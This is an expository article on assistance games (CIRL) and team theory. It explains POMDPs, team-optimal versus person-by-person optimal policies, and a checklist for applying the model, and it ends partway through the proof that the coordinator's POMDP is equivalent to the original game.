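# Assistance games as team problems, and their reduction to a single-agent POMDP

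## What an assistance game is and what has been proved about it

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works on a person's behalf without initially knowing what the person wants. It has two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what the payoff depends on, so the robot has to learn her wishes from her behaviour while helping her. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) set out the standard version and called it a CIRL game. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, treats CIRL as the older name for assistance games, but Hadfield-Menell, in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, called it the simplest base case of a wider family. With one human and one robot, the two names are interchangeable.

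In most of artificial intelligence, a designer writes down an objective and the machine pursues it, but people are bad at writing down objectives. Assistance games are meant to address this problem. If a designer rewards a robot vacuum cleaner for cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. One remedy is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of methods that infer a reward function from observed behaviour, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two faults in it. First, a robot that watches someone get her morning coffee and adopts her reward function will try to get coffee for itself. This is easily fixed by giving the robot the objective of maximising the human's reward. Second, and more fundamentally, IRL assumes that the person goes about her task efficiently, as if no one were learning from her. Someone who knows that a robot is learning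 from her may slow down, explain, or show it where the spare coffee is. An earlier model by Fern and co-authors, the hidden-goal MDP, included a helpful machine and an unknown goal but treated the human as part of the environment. The 2016 paper instead models her as a player who chooses her own actions.

### Deciding without seeing everything

The definition builds on two older models of a single decision-maker. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the standard account of both.

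The simpler of the two is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for each action in each state. The probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions; in an MDP it need only assign an action to each state. The usual score of a policy is its expected total reward, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35 per cent of its full value. One can also read this discount as a 10 per cent chance that the process ends at each step.

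A standard teaching problem, *Crying Baby*, illustrates this. The baby is either hungry or sated, and the carer can feed it, sing to it or ignore it. Feeding always sates the baby. If the carer sings or ignores it, a hungry baby stays hungry and a sated one has a 10 per cent chance of becoming hungry. The carer loses 10 points for each step the baby is hungry, 5 for feeding it and half a point for singing. If she could see hunger directly, this would be an MDP, and her policy would specify one action for each of the two states.

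She cannot see whether the baby is hungry. She hears only crying or quiet, and neither is conclusive, because an ignored baby cries 80 per cent of the time when hungry and 10 per cent of the time when sated. The problem is therefore a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP plus a set of observations and a table of the probability of each observation given the action and the resulting state.

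Since the carer does not know the state, she keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the states. Suppose she starts at fifty-fifty, ignores the baby and hears it cry. She first allows for what may have changed in the meantime. The sated half of her belief loses a tenth to hunger, so hunger now stands at 0.55 and satiety at 0.45. Then she weighs each state by how well it accounts for the crying: 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44 for hungry, 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045 for sated. Rescaled so that the two sum to one, these give a probability of hunger of about 0.91. Had the baby been quiet, the same arithmetic would have given about 0.21. This is Bayes' rule, and in general form the new belief *b′* after action *a* and observation *o* is

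$$b'(s') \propto O(s',a,o)\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s),$$

where *T* is the transition function and *O* the table of observation probabilities.

Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief a sufficient statistic because, once the carer has computed it correctly, she can learn nothing more about the present state from earlier cries and feeds. A POMDP policy can therefore be a rule that maps beliefs to actions, such as "feed whenever hunger is more likely than not".

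A POMDP can also handle actions that are useful for the information they provide, such as singing to the baby. Singing has the same effect on hunger as ignoring the baby, and it lowers the reward by half a point. But a sated baby never cries during a song and a hungry one does so 90 per cent of the time, so if the baby cries during a song, the carer knows it is hungry. The formalism needs no separate category for such actions, because the value of what she learns is included in the same sum as everything else. With γ = 0.9 and no end date, the carer never sings under the best policy, but in some versions with a fixed number of steps she does.

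Nobody chose the baby's crying habits, so the carer treats the 80 per cent figure as fixed and plans around it. In an assistance game, the robot also gets noisy evidence, in this case about a person's hidden wishes, but the evidence is her actions, and she may choose them with the robot's interpretation in mind. The probability of an action given a wish therefore depends on her policy, which is part of what has to be solved for.

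### The CIRL game, item by item

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game as a list of items, most of them familiar from the MDP:

- **States**, $\mathcal{S}$: the possible conditions of the world, which both players observe.
- **Two action sets**, $\mathcal{A}^H$ for the human and $\mathcal{A}^R$ for the robot. They can differ, and in interesting cases they do.
- **Transitions**, $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$: the probability of each next state, given the current state and what both players did.
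- **Reward parameters**, Θ: the set of things the human might want. One member of it, θ, holds for the whole game, and only the human observes it. θ need not be a number. *AssistanceZero* (2025) offers the example of a coding task in which it is a set of tests that the finished program should pass.
- **The shared reward**, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$: a single number for each combination of state, actions and parameter, which goes to both players alike.
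- **The prior**, $P_0(s_0, \theta)$: a probability distribution over the starting state and θ. Both players know it.
- **The discount factor**, γ, as before, between 0 and 1.

The initial state and θ are first drawn from the prior, and only the human sees θ. At each step, both players observe the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. They then receive the reward and observe each other's actions, and the world moves to its next state.

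The robot receives the reward only in the sense that it counts towards the robot's score; the robot never observes it. In the formal definition, the human's policy takes θ and the history so far and returns an action, while the robot's policy takes only the history, which contains states and actions but no rewards. If the robot could observe rewards, one or two would often be enough to reveal θ.

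Later papers vary these rules. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the human moves first within each step, and the robot sees her action before choosing its own. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which θ may differ from round to round and the assistant does see the reward. Such changes alter what the robot can know when it acts, so a result about one version does not automatically carry over to another.

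A pair of policies, one for each player, is a joint policy. Its value is the expected discounted reward

$$J(\pi^H,\pi^R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\right],$$

and the best joint policy is the one with the highest value. The expectation runs over θ as well as over the accidents of play. So the criterion rates a pair by its average performance across all the people the human might turn out to be, weighted by the prior, and the best pair may serve some of them rather poorly.

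Two consequences follow from the definition alone. First, because the human and the robot share a payoff, both gain when the robot understands the human. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although the definition mentions neither. Second, these games differ from ordinary planning because the robot can get evidence about θ from the human during play. Russell points out that if the robot could never learn anything about θ, one could replace the unknown reward with its average under the prior, leaving an ordinary problem with a definite objective. That replacement fails when evidence about θ can still arrive.

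### The office-supplies game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small game. A human wants paperclips and staples, and her preference between them is θ, a number from 0 to 1. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, whichever player makes it. The robot starts with a uniform prior over θ.

The game has two rounds. In the first, only the human's action counts; in the second, only the robot's. Writing the number of paperclips first and the number of staples second, their options are:

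| Round | Who acts | Options (paperclips, staples) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | (0, 2), (1, 1) or (2, 0) |
| 2 | Robot, having seen the human's choice | (0, 90), (50, 50) or (90, 0) |

After the second round the game is over. The state records how many paperclips and staples the human owns and which round it is.

For example, suppose a human has θ = 0.8, so she much prefers paperclips, and there is no discount between the rounds. If she makes two paperclips, she earns 1.6. If the robot then makes 90 paperclips, it adds 72, for a total of 73.6. An even split of 50 and 50 would have added 50, and 90 staples only 18. The robot makes more items in total when it splits, 100 against 90, so specialising scores higher only if her preference is strong enough.

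The human's own output is worth at most 2 points, while the robot's choice can change the total by dozens of points. But the robot learns about θ only from her first-round choice, and she has just three options for expressing a preference that can take any value between 0 and 1.

### The result of 2016, and a caution attached to it

Finding the best joint policy looks much harder than solving a POMDP, because it requires choosing two policies that depend on different information, and how good each one is depends on the other. Problems in which several agents have different information but share one payoff are the subject of team theory, which goes back to work by Radner and others in the mid-twentieth century.

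Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that assistance games are unusually tractable team problems. For every CIRL game there is a POMDP, with a single decision-maker, whose solution yields the best joint policy. The proof relies on the human's knowledge of θ being the only private information in the game. It also follows that some best pair of policies needs nothing from the past except the current state and the robot's belief about θ. That belief summarizes the history, as the carer's probability of hunger summarized the earlier cries.

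The reduction makes assistance games easier to solve, but they are still hard. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* noted that POMDPs are themselves difficult, and ten years later Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still describe computing optimal strategies during play as intractable in general. Most of the games researchers had solved before *AssistanceZero* were tiny, with around ten possible values of θ or fewer.

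The paper also raises a problem that more computing power would not remove. It says of finding the optimal pair, "This is not the same as 'solving' a CIRL game". The optimal pair is the best that the human and robot can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ, and in practice they have no chance to do so. There may also be several optimal pairs, and the human's policy from one may not work with the robot's policy from another. Suppose a person can ask for tea or coffee by putting her mug on the left or right of the counter. Either code works equally well if both use it, but if she uses one and the robot uses the other, she always gets the wrong drink. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same problem in a related game where the human's actions serve only as messages. Performance can be optimal when her encoding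 matches the robot's decoding and arbitrarily poor when it does not.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues distinguish two difficulties. The first is computational, since the number of joint policies grows exponentially with the size of the game. The second is coordination, since two separate parties have to arrive at policies that fit together. The 2016 theorem addresses the first. The reduction avoids the second by assuming that someone can program both players, which the 2016 paper's conclusion calls "clearly infeasible in reality". Hadfield-Menell made the same point on AXRP, where he described the human's policy as "not arbitrary or controllable" because it is limited by biology, training and upbringing.

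The theorem concerns the best pair of policies, one for the human and one for the robot, and the value of that pair depends on the human following her policy. But an engineer who builds an assistant designs only the robot's policy. What can we conclude from the theorem about a robot used by a person whose policy nobody designed?

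## Checking that the problem is a team problem

The 2016 theorem is about team problems, so before applying it to a particular person and machine, one has to check that they form a team. The word is stricter here than in ordinary speech, because every outcome must be worth the same to all the members. For example, two flatmates who mostly agree about the kitchen are not a team if each would rather the other did the washing-up.

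### The team of Marschak and Radner

Marschak's *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) introduced the team as "a particularly simple form of organization", to study before the more complicated ones. That year Radner and Marschak (1955) also wrote a discussion paper, *Team Decision Problems*, which Radner published in a statistics journal in 1962. Their book, *Economic Theory of Teams*, followed in 1972. Arrow (1982) explains in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* that Marschak wanted to bring the cost of information into economics. If communication were free, one office could collect all the facts and make every decision. Since it is not, each person has to act on what they happen to know.

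Their model starts with a state of nature, *x*, which covers everything relevant that the members do not control. Each member *i* receives a signal $y_i$, which depends on *x* and usually reveals only part of it. A rule $\alpha_i$ turns that signal into an action. A payoff function *u* then assigns one number to the state and the actions together. Given a probability distribution over *x*, the problem is to find the rules that achieve

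$$\max_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n}\ \mathbb{E}\big[u\big(x,\alpha_1(y_1),\dots,\alpha_n(y_n)\big)\big].$$

The maximum runs over all the rules at once, and someone has to choose them before any signal arrives.

Arrow works through an example with any number of resource managers; two are enough here. Each holds a stock of a different material and knows only the size of his own. A unit of their joint product uses one unit of each material and is worth 1. Material that a manager holds back earns, say, 0.3 a unit in some other use. If one manager sends more than his colleague, the excess is wasted. Arrow shows that when the stocks are statistically independent, the best rule is for each manager to send his whole stock, up to a ceiling that is the same for everyone. The managers can work out this ceiling in advance from the probabilities, so they can coordinate without learning each other's stocks.

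An assistance game translates into these terms as follows:

| Team theory | Assistance game |
|---|---|
| State of nature, *x* | θ, the starting state, and the chance events behind each transition |
| Probability distribution over *x* | The prior $P_0$ and the transition function *T* |
| Signals, $y_i$ | For the human, θ and the history so far; for the robot, the history alone |
| Rules, $\alpha_i$ | The policies $\pi^H$ and $\pi^R$ |
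| Payoff, *u* | The discounted sum of the shared reward |
| Expected payoff | $J(\pi^H,\pi^R)$ |

An assistance game fits the basic team model closely but not perfectly. The robot's signal includes the human's past actions, whereas a signal in the basic model depends only on nature, and this difference matters a good deal.

The translation also carries over the assumption that one designer can program every player. Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, ask the reader to imagine a systems engineer programming a set of computers, each standing for one manager. They explicitly leave aside what would induce real managers to follow the program. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded that nobody can program both players of an assistance game, a difficulty that team theory had set aside from early on.

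### Best together and best one at a time

Choosing all the rules together is different from having each member choose well given what the others do. Suppose two people must each go left or right without consulting each other, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | B goes left | B goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes left** | 10 | 0 |
| **A goes right** | 0 | 6 |

Both going left is team-optimal, because no other joint policy gives more than 10. But if both go right, neither has any reason to switch alone, since the payoff would fall from 6 to 0. A joint policy is person-by-person optimal if no member can improve it by changing only their own rule. In a game with a common payoff, this is the same as a Nash equilibrium.

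Every team-optimal pair is person-by-person optimal, since any improvement by one member would produce a better pair. The converse is false, and a person-by-person optimal pair can be arbitrarily worse than the best pair. If the 10 were a million, for example, both going right would still be person-by-person optimal, with a value of 6. Mahajan and Mannan (2013) make the same point about control problems in general in *Decentralized stochastic control*.

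This affects how one can search for a solution. A natural method is to find B's best response to A's current rule, then A's best response to B's new rule, and to keep alternating until neither rule changes. The payoff never falls, but the result can depend on the starting rules and on who adjusts first. Suppose A starts on the left and B on the right. If B adjusts first, he joins A on the left and they get 10. If A adjusts first, she joins B on the right and they get 6, which neither can improve by changing alone.

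Mahajan and Mannan also observe that isolating one controller's optimization problem requires specifying what all the others do. So "the best policy for the robot" is an incomplete description unless we also specify the human's policy. Training a robot and a simulated human in alternation until neither improves can establish at most person-by-person optimality, whereas the 2016 theorem concerns the team-optimal pair.

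### Radner's conditions

In some teams the distinction disappears. Radner's 1962 paper gave conditions for this, and Yüksel and Saldi (2017), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures, and Optimal Solutions*, restate a later generalization of them. They write in terms of costs to minimize; for payoffs, the conditions are these:

- The team is static, meaning that nothing one member does affects what another member sees.
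- Each action is a number, or a list of numbers, that the member can vary continuously.
- For every state of nature, the payoff is a smooth and concave function of all the actions together. Concave means that a straight line joining two points on the graph never rises above it, so the landscape has no separate peaks.

Given some technical conditions on the expectations, a set of rules is then team-optimal if no member can gain by slightly changing their own action. If the payoff is strictly concave, it is also the only team-optimal set of rules.

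The reason is that if a spot on a smooth hill is level from north to south and from east to west, it is level in every direction. On a concave hill, a level spot is the top.

Smoothness matters as well as concavity, as a simplified version of Arrow's example shows. Suppose both managers know that each stock is 10 units. If both send everything, the payoff is 10. If both hold everything back, it is 2 × 10 × 0.3 = 6, and if only one sends his stock, it is 3. The payoff is concave, but it has a kink where the two contributions are equal. From any such point, a manager who sends one more unit lowers the payoff by 0.3, and one who sends one less lowers it by 0.7. So every pair of equal contributions is person-by-person optimal, including the pair in which neither sends anything, even though the payoff rises from 6 to 10 as both contributions increase together from 0 to 10.

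A finite assistance game falls further outside the conditions. In the office-supplies game the human chooses from three bundles, and she has no option between two paperclips and one of each to try as a small adjustment. Letting the players randomize does not help. If both players in the left–right game go left with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 10*p*² + 6(1 − *p*)². This is 6 at *p* = 0, 4 at *p* = ½ and 10 at *p* = 1, so both ends are local maxima. The assistance game is also not static, because the robot sees what the human does. Checking each player's policy separately is therefore not enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid the problem by introducing a coordinator, an imaginary decision-maker who sets both players' rules at once.

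### What changes when interests differ

Economists more often study organizations whose members do not share a payoff. In a principal–agent problem, a principal relies on an agent who has his own interests and who knows or does something the principal cannot observe. *Roy Radner and incentive theory* (Maskin, 2001) gives an example. If the agent works, output is 2 or 0 with equal probability, and if he shirks, it is always 0. Working adds 1 to expected output and costs the agent ⅛, so he would work if he and the principal were a team. But the principal receives the output, so an agent paid a flat wage shirks.

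To get the agent to work, the principal has to pay him at least ¼ more when output is high than when it is low, because he collects the difference only half the time. Payments of ¾ and ¼ would work, leaving the agent an expected ⅜ and the principal ½. If the agent dislikes risk, pay that varies with output causes a further loss by exposing him to luck. None of this would be necessary if both of them valued output minus effort, but only the agent bears the small effort cost.

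Private information can cause trouble even when nobody shirks. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, considers a conglomerate whose branch managers report to a head, who makes a decision that affects them all. A manager who cares only about his own branch may gain by sending false information. Suppose the head has one machine to allocate, worth 6 to branch A and 10 to branch B. If the manager of A claims it is worth 12 to his branch, he gets it, and the firm loses 4.

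Groves's solution adds a payment to each branch's own profit. The payment equals what the head expects all the other branches to earn, minus a fixed charge. Before the charge, the manager of A now receives 10 if he tells the truth, because B then gets the machine, and 6 if he lies. His best choice is now also the best one for the firm, and the head does not need to know whether any particular report is accurate. Groves proves this for organizations in which the branches face independent circumstances and only the head's decision links them.

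He also describes a simpler scheme, in which the head pays each employee a fixed salary plus a positive share of the total payoff. This requires the head to know the total payoff. A manager who receives 2 per cent of the firm's profit ranks every plan the same way as someone who receives all of it. Two parties can therefore behave as a team without receiving the same payoff, as long as one payoff is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

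An assistance game has the common payoff by definition, so nobody has to arrange payments, and only the difference in information is left.

### Who knows what, and when

When team members share a common payoff, much of the difficulty of their problem depends on its information structure, which specifies what each member knows at each time. Yüksel and Saldi use a classification by the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen. He treats each action as taken by a separate decision-maker, so a person who acts twice counts as two decision-makers.

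An information structure is classical if everyone who acts knows everything that earlier actors knew. It is partially nested, a weaker condition, if Bob knows what Ann knew when she acted whenever her action affects what he sees. All other structures are nonclassical. In a partially nested team, Bob learns nothing new from Ann's action. He has her information and knows her rule, because the team fixed its rules in advance, so he can already work out what she will do.

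In an assistance game, the condition holds for the robot's actions. They affect what the human sees, but she already knows everything the robot knows, since both observe the same history. The condition fails for the human's actions, because they affect what the robot sees and the robot does not know the θ behind them. The structure is therefore nonclassical, and her actions both change the world and serve as signals about θ. If the robot could observe θ directly, the structure would be classical and the problem would reduce to an ordinary MDP.

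When actions also serve as signals, even a tiny problem can be very hard. In 1968 Witsenhausen published a counterexample with only two agents, a mover and a guesser. The mover sees a random number and may shift it, with a penalty proportional to the square of the shift. The guesser sees the shifted number with random noise added and has to estimate it, with a penalty equal to the square of the error. The original number and the noise are both normally distributed. In partially nested problems of this kind, some best pair of rules is linear, meaning that each action is proportional to the signal, apart from a constant. Witsenhausen's problem is not partially nested, and its best rules need not be linear.

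*On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, 2015) reports that a best pair of rules exists and is not linear, but that its explicit form is unknown. Once the mover's rule is fixed, the guesser's rule is easy to find, since the best estimate is the average of the possible numbers given what the guesser saw. But after substituting this estimate into the total cost, the cost is no longer a convex function of the mover's rule, so a search can get stuck in a local minimum. For instance, the mover can lower the total cost by pushing the number towards one of a few widely spaced values, which the guesser can tell apart despite the noise.

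Assistance games are easier than Witsenhausen's problem in one important respect, because the robot has no private information. In Witsenhausen's problem, each agent knows something the other does not, since the mover never observes the noise.

### Why teaching appears

The office-supplies game shows how the human's incentive to teach arises from the shared reward. A human who knows the robot's policy chooses her bundle *a* to maximize

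$$R_1(a;\theta)+R_2\big(\pi^R(a);\theta\big).$$

The first term is the value of what she makes. The second is the value of what the robot makes after seeing *a*.

Suppose her θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. Two paperclips are worth 1.04 to her, and one of each is worth 1. If she considered only her own output, she would make two paperclips. But suppose the robot responds to two paperclips by making 90 more, worth 46.8 to her, and to one of each by making 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore makes one of each, giving up 0.04 in the first round to gain 3.2 in the second. She is only maximizing the sum over both rounds, though an observer would say that she is teaching the robot.

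She teaches only because the payoff is common and the robot does not know θ. If the robot already knew θ, the second term would not depend on what she did, and she would make two paperclips. She would do the same if she did not care what the robot produced. If she cared about the robot's output but ranked the options differently from the robot, she would still choose her action for its effect on the robot's beliefs, but she might try to mislead it.

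### A checklist for a proposed application

Someone who proposes to treat a real person and a real machine as an assistance game should check six things.

1. **Both receive the same reward.** A positive multiple plus a constant is harmless, as in Groves's profit-sharing scheme, provided that the robot's multiple does not vary with θ. If it does, the robot gives extra weight to some of the people it might be serving. If the two rewards rank outcomes differently, there is no single quantity *J* to maximize, so the "best joint policy" is undefined. The human may also have reason to deceive the robot, and the robot to manipulate her.

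2. **Both start from the same prior.** Otherwise they can disagree about the expected payoff of the same joint policy while agreeing about the value of every outcome. Suppose a woman gives a hint that is four times as likely from someone who wants tea as from someone who wants coffee. If the robot starts at fifty-fifty, it ends up 80 per cent confident that she wants tea. If it starts with a 5 per cent probability of tea, the same hint brings it only to about 17 per cent, and she gets coffee. She chose a hint that was good enough for the prior she thought the robot had.

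3. **Both discount the future at the same rate.** Teaching usually has a cost now and a benefit later, so it is sensitive to γ. Consider a demonstration that costs 1 point and earns 3 points two steps later. At γ = 0.9 the benefit is worth 2.43 and the demonstration is worthwhile, but at γ = 0.5 it is worth 0.75 and the demonstration is not. If the designer computes the joint policy with the higher figure and the human acts on the lower one, the robot will wait for lessons that never come.

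4. **The human bears no effort cost that the robot's reward omits.** Explaining, correcting and answering questions all take time. If the shared reward includes this cost, the robot asks only when an answer is worth the trouble. If she alone bears it, the two are in the position of Maskin's principal and agent. Say an answer costs her 2 points and improves the outcome by 1. A robot that leaves out her cost will go on asking, and she will stop answering. It may then treat her silence as evidence about θ when she is merely tired of the questions.

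5. **The robot's objective contains no extra penalty or bonus.** Designers may have good reasons to penalize a robot for using energy or causing side effects. If the human cares about these things too, the penalty belongs in the shared reward. If it appears only in the robot's objective, the robot will sacrifice her payoff to avoid it: with a private charge of 5 points a trip, it will not fetch something worth 4 points to her. Once she notices this, she has a reason to exaggerate how much she wants things. A bonus for keeping her engaged would cause the same kind of conflict. The designer may still decide that such a term is worth having, but the theorem no longer covers the result.

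6. **There is one human, or a group that has agreed on a single payoff.** If two people want different things, each may gain by overstating their own wishes, like Groves's branch managers. Choosing a weight for each person gives the robot a definite objective, but it does not make the people a team, because each still acts on their own payoff. They would have to adopt the weighted total as their own, or accept payments that have the same effect. Even then, if each person has private knowledge of their own wishes, the game has more than one holder of private information. It is a team problem, but not one that the 2016 proof covers.

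## Rewriting the team problem as one decision-maker's POMDP

Once a human and a robot have passed these checks, the next step is to turn their problem into one that a single decision-maker can solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took the method from control theory, where Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis had worked it out in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012) for any number of controllers who share part of what they know. The 2012 paper introduces the method with a problem small enough to solve by counting.

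### Splitting a problem by what everyone knows

Two controllers each choose between two actions, and they share one payoff that depends on both choices and the state of nature. Both see a common signal, and each also sees a private signal. Each signal has two possible values. For example, two stallholders split their takings equally. Both hear whether rain is forecast, and each knows whether his own stock has arrived. Each then decides whether to open his stall.

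A complete rule for one stallholder covers four situations, since the forecast can be wet or dry and his stock can be there or not. With two actions in each situation, he has 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The two stallholders have 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of rules, and a brute-force search computes the expected payoff of every pair.

We can now add a coordinator who hears the forecast but knows nothing about the deliveries. She then gives each stallholder a prescription, such as "open if your stock has come, otherwise stay at home". A prescription covers two situations, stock or no stock, so each stallholder has four possible prescriptions and together they have 16 pairs. The coordinator evaluates 16 pairs for a wet day and 16 for a dry one, 32 in all, and finds the same best plan.

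The shortcut works because the expected payoff is a sum with one term for each forecast:

$$J = P(\text{rain})\,\mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{rain}] + P(\text{dry})\,\mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{dry}].$$

The wet-day prescriptions affect only the first term and the dry-day prescriptions affect only the second, so she can maximize each term separately. The brute-force search tests all 16 dry-day pairs again for every wet-day pair. With ten forecasts, it would compare 16¹⁰ pairs of rules, more than a trillion, while the coordinator would check only 160 pairs of prescriptions.

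She could not similarly split the problem by whether the first stallholder's stock has arrived, because the second stallholder does not know whether it has and so must act the same way in both cases. The coordinator may therefore use only common information, meaning what all the controllers know.

Mahajan and Mannan reach the same design by working out what form a step-by-step calculation of everyone's best rule must take. All the controllers must be able to follow the calculation, so each step can depend only on what they all know. Each step must also produce a function for each controller, from its private information to an action, because a single action chosen from common knowledge would ignore what that controller knows privately.

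They describe a prescription as a partial evaluation, which means filling in some of a function's inputs and leaving the rest open. Setting *x* = 2 in *x*² + *xy* + *y*² gives 4 + 2*y* + *y*², a function of *y* alone. In the same way, putting "rain" into a stallholder's complete rule gives a smaller rule that depends only on his stock.

In an older method from control theory, a designer chooses complete rules for every controller without watching the system run. Nayyar and colleagues point out that their coordinator has an easier task at each step, because she has already seen the common information and needs to choose only the part of each rule that applies to it.

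The stallholders can do the coordinator's calculation together the evening before and write down the prescriptions for each forecast, so they do not need to hire her. As Mahajan and Mannan put it, the planning is centralized even though the controllers later act separately.

### Why the robot cannot simply take over the planning

Making the robot the single decision-maker in an assistance game does not work directly. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a cooking game to explain why. The human wants either a sandwich, which takes two units of bread and one of meat, or tomato soup, which takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. At each step, she and the robot each prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. Both score 1 if they complete the meal she wants, and 0 otherwise.

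If she picked ingredients by a fixed rule, the robot could account for it in its plan, as the carer did with the baby's crying. But if the robot will treat tomatoes as a sign that she wants soup, she has a reason to start with tomatoes whenever she wants soup. Her behaviour therefore depends on the robot's plan, whereas a POMDP must specify the probabilities of her actions before planning begins.

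A coordinator avoids this circularity by choosing the behaviour of both players. The coordinator sees the states and actions so far, because both players see them, but not θ. The robot has no private information, so its prescription is just an action. The human knows θ, so her prescription is a function δ that assigns an action to every possible θ. In the cooking game, the coordinator might prescribe that the robot prepares bread, and that the human prepares bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup.

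### The coordinator's POMDP, item by item

Given a CIRL game, the coordinator's problem consists of the following items.

- **Hidden state**, (*s*, θ): the state of the world together with the reward parameter. The coordinator can see *s*, so θ is the only part that is really hidden from her.
- **Action**, (δ, $a^R$): a prescription for the human and an action for the robot.
- **Transition**: the human does δ(θ), and the next state is *s′* with probability $T(s' \mid s, \delta(\theta), a^R)$. θ stays the same.
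- **Observation**, (*s′*, $a^H$): the next state and what the human did, where $a^H = \delta(\theta)$. The coordinator already knows what the robot did, because she chose it.
- **Reward**, $R(s, \delta(\theta), a^R; \theta)$: the shared reward of the original game. The coordinator, like the robot, does not observe it.
- **Starting belief**, $b_0(\theta) = P_0(\theta \mid s_0)$: the prior over θ, given the starting state.
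- **Discount factor**, γ, as in the original game.

This is a POMDP because the current hidden state and action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next hidden state and observation, regardless of earlier history. Together, θ and δ determine the human's action, and the rules of the original game determine the rest. Earlier history would matter if we left θ out of the hidden state, because the human's past actions would then help to predict her next one.

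### How the belief changes

After each step, the coordinator updates her belief about θ by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\cdot \mathbf{1}[\delta(\theta)=a^H]\cdot T(s' \mid s,a^H,a^R).$$

The middle factor equals 1 if the prescription assigns the observed action to θ, and 0 if it does not. The last factor is the probability that the world moved to *s′*. It is the same for every θ, because in a CIRL game θ affects what the human wants and has no direct effect on how the world works. It therefore cancels when the coordinator rescales the belief to sum to one, leaving

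$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\cdot \mathbf{1}[\delta(\theta)=a^H].$$

If the transition probabilities depended on θ, the last factor would stay in the formula, and physical events could also provide evidence about what the human wants.

Suppose we add a salad to the cooking game and the coordinator's belief is 0.5 for the sandwich, 0.3 for the soup and 0.2 for the salad. She prescribes bread for a human who wants the sandwich or the soup, and tomatoes for one who wants the salad. The human prepares bread, so the coordinator sets the salad's probability to zero and divides the other two by their sum, 0.8, which gives 0.625 for the sandwich and 0.375 for the soup.

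Once the coordinator has fixed δ, θ determines the human's action, so each observation either rules out a value of θ or leaves its weight unchanged relative to the other remaining values. This is cruder than the carer's reasoning about the baby, whose crying was never conclusive. The sandwich, for example, is 5/3 times as likely as the soup both before and after the human prepares bread. For a given starting state, every belief that can arise is therefore the starting belief restricted to some subset of Θ. With three meals, there are at most seven such beliefs.

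The robot can make the same calculation. It knows the plan, so it knows which δ applied, and it saw what the human did. So the coordinator's belief is also the robot's belief.

### Choosing a prescription

Let *V*(*s*, *b*) be the highest expected discounted reward that the coordinator can obtain from state *s* with belief *b*. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a situation through the values of the situations that can follow:

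$$V(s,b)=\max_{\delta,\,a^R}\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\Big[R(s,\delta(\theta),a^R;\theta)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,\delta(\theta),a^R)\,V\big(s',b_{\delta,\delta(\theta)}\big)\Big].$$

Here $b_{\delta,a}$ is the updated belief after the human does *a* under prescription δ. The first term in the square brackets is the immediate reward, and the second is the discounted future value, including the benefit of a better-informed robot.

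If the game has a last step, the coordinator plans backwards from it. Nayyar and colleagues show that if the game goes on forever and γ is less than 1, she can use the same rule for choosing prescriptions at every step.

She has to choose δ as a whole, because she cannot find the best action for each θ separately. In the earlier example, where a person asks for tea or coffee by putting her mug on the left or the right of the counter, suppose the robot starts with a 60 per cent probability that she wants coffee, and the right drink is worth 1. If the prescription puts the mug on the left in both cases, the robot learns nothing and makes coffee, so the expected payoff is 0.6. If the prescription changes only for someone who wants coffee, so that she puts the mug on the right, the robot makes tea when it sees the mug on the left, and the expected payoff rises to 1. The payoff for someone who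 wants tea rises from 0 to 1, even though she still puts her mug on the left.

The information an action conveys depends on what the human would have done if she had wanted something else, so the coordinator has to compare complete prescriptions. The number of prescriptions grows exponentially with the number of values of θ.

### Why the two problems have the same solution

Nayyar and colleagues prove, for their general model, that the coordinator's problem and the original game are equivalent. Their argument is short enough to give in full for an assistance game, and it must show both directions of the equivalence.

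First, take any joint policy for the human and the robot, assuming for now that neither randomizes. After a history *h* of states and actions, the human's policy assigns an action to each θ, and the robot's policy gives one action. The coordinator, who has seen the same history, can set

$$\delta_h(\theta)=\pi^H(h,\theta), \qquad a^R_h=\pi^R(h).$$

Suppose that the original game and the coordinator's version start with the same $s_0$ and θ, and that the same random draws decide chance events in both. The human and the robot then choose the same first actions in both versions, so the world moves to the same next state. The histories are still identical, so the second actions are also the same, and so on for every later step. The two versions therefore give the same rewards for any random draws, and so have the same expected reward.

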